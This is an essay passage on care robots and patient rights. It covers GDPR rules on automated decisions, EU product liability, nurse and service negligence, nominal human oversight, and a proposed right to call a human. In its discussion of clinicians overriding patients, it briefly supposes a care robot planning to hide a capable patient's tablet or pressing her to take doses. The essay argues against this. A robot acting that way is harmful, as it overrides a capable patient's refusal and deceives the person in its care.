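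Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives patients the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, a specific law or the patient's explicit consent can justify an exception. If the decision uses health data, only explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest can justify one. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the patient can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

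A reminder to take a tablet would hardly count as a significant decision, but a refusal to renew somebody's insulin probably would. Adding a clerk who approves everything may not exempt a system from the EU rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

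The manufacturer is one of three parties that may be liable if a robot's mistake injures Ruth. An EU directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Ruth would have to show a defect, an injury and a link between them. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it as long as she shows that it is likely.

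The liability of the care service and the nurse falls mainly under national law and usually depends on whether they took reasonable care. If a software update moved Ruth's dose to the wrong hour, she would have a claim against the maker. If the service gave one nurse 240 patients, the claim would be against the service for its staffing. If the nurse read "fell twice today after the tablet" and did nothing, the nurse may have been negligent, though her employer would normally pay the compensation. More than one of the three can be liable for the same injury.

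### Does oversight make a decision rightful?

Defenders of care robots can argue that oversight solves the problem of authority. If a clinician delegates a decision that is hers to make, watches what the robot does and can reverse it, the robot's decision counts as hers and is as legitimate as one she made herself.

Human oversight may be only nominal. A physician who approves 200 renewals in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to make a decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an interviewee complains that people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human looks it over.

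Clinicians arguably need not consider every action a care robot takes. A doctor who sets a six-hour gap between painkillers makes one decision, which the machine applies hundreds of times, and she then has to check only that the limit still suits the patient. This argument is good for fixed rules and for an insulin pump with agreed limits. It is much weaker for a robot that uses a language model to work out its own response to a patient's refusal, because no clinician has considered that response beforehand.

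Nominal oversight can also leave the overseer with the blame, which is the "moral crumple zone" that Kimani described. The Istanbul nurses insisted on being free to reject a machine's advice because they would have to answer for the result. A fair rule would hold each person responsible for what they could control: the nurse for an alert she had time to read, the manager for the number of patients per nurse, and the maker for the software. After an accident, though, the log will show the nurse's name beside an unread alert, and an investigator may wrongly blame her unless it also shows the 95 other alerts that arrived that day.

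Clinicians override patients too, and this is the objection that matters most to Ruth. Care workers in Melbourne hid tablets in yoghurt with no machine involved, and in most versions of the Finnish story a human doctor ordered the nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. A robot's plan to hide Ruth's tablet would still be wrong if a nurse approved it.

A nurse may notice a patient's fear, change her own mind, and lose her licence if she behaves badly. These advantages make abuse less likely, but they do not entitle her to override a patient who is capable of deciding. She should therefore always be able to stop the robot from pressing Ruth to take a dose, but not to make it give one that Ruth refused while capable of deciding.

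### A right to call a human

In most oversight, the staff or the machine decides when a human looks at a case. The GDPR lets patients demand human review, but only for significant automated decisions, and usually after the decision. Ruth has a good claim to a broader right to reach a person whenever the robot presses her, withholds something or tells her something she doubts, because she is often the only one who knows that anything is wrong. The right would also make refusing easier for her, since she could explain her reasons once to a nurse instead of every evening to the robot.

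The obvious objection is that the calls would take too much of the nurse's time. If each of her 120 patients called once a fortnight for eight minutes, the calls would use about 69 of her 120 minutes each day. Some people would call because they were lonely. A service might answer that these calls are worth having, particularly if the robot has replaced a daily visit, but it would still have to pay for the time. It could send simple questions to a pharmacist and keep the nurse for symptoms and refusals.

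The right to call a human would do little for patients who cannot use it. Someone with advanced dementia may not remember the button, so the robot and her carers would have to call for her, and a human should visit at set intervals even if nobody has called. For Ruth, a promised response time and a button that works without the robot's permission would be enough, provided that the person who answers can change the settings and turn off the alarm.
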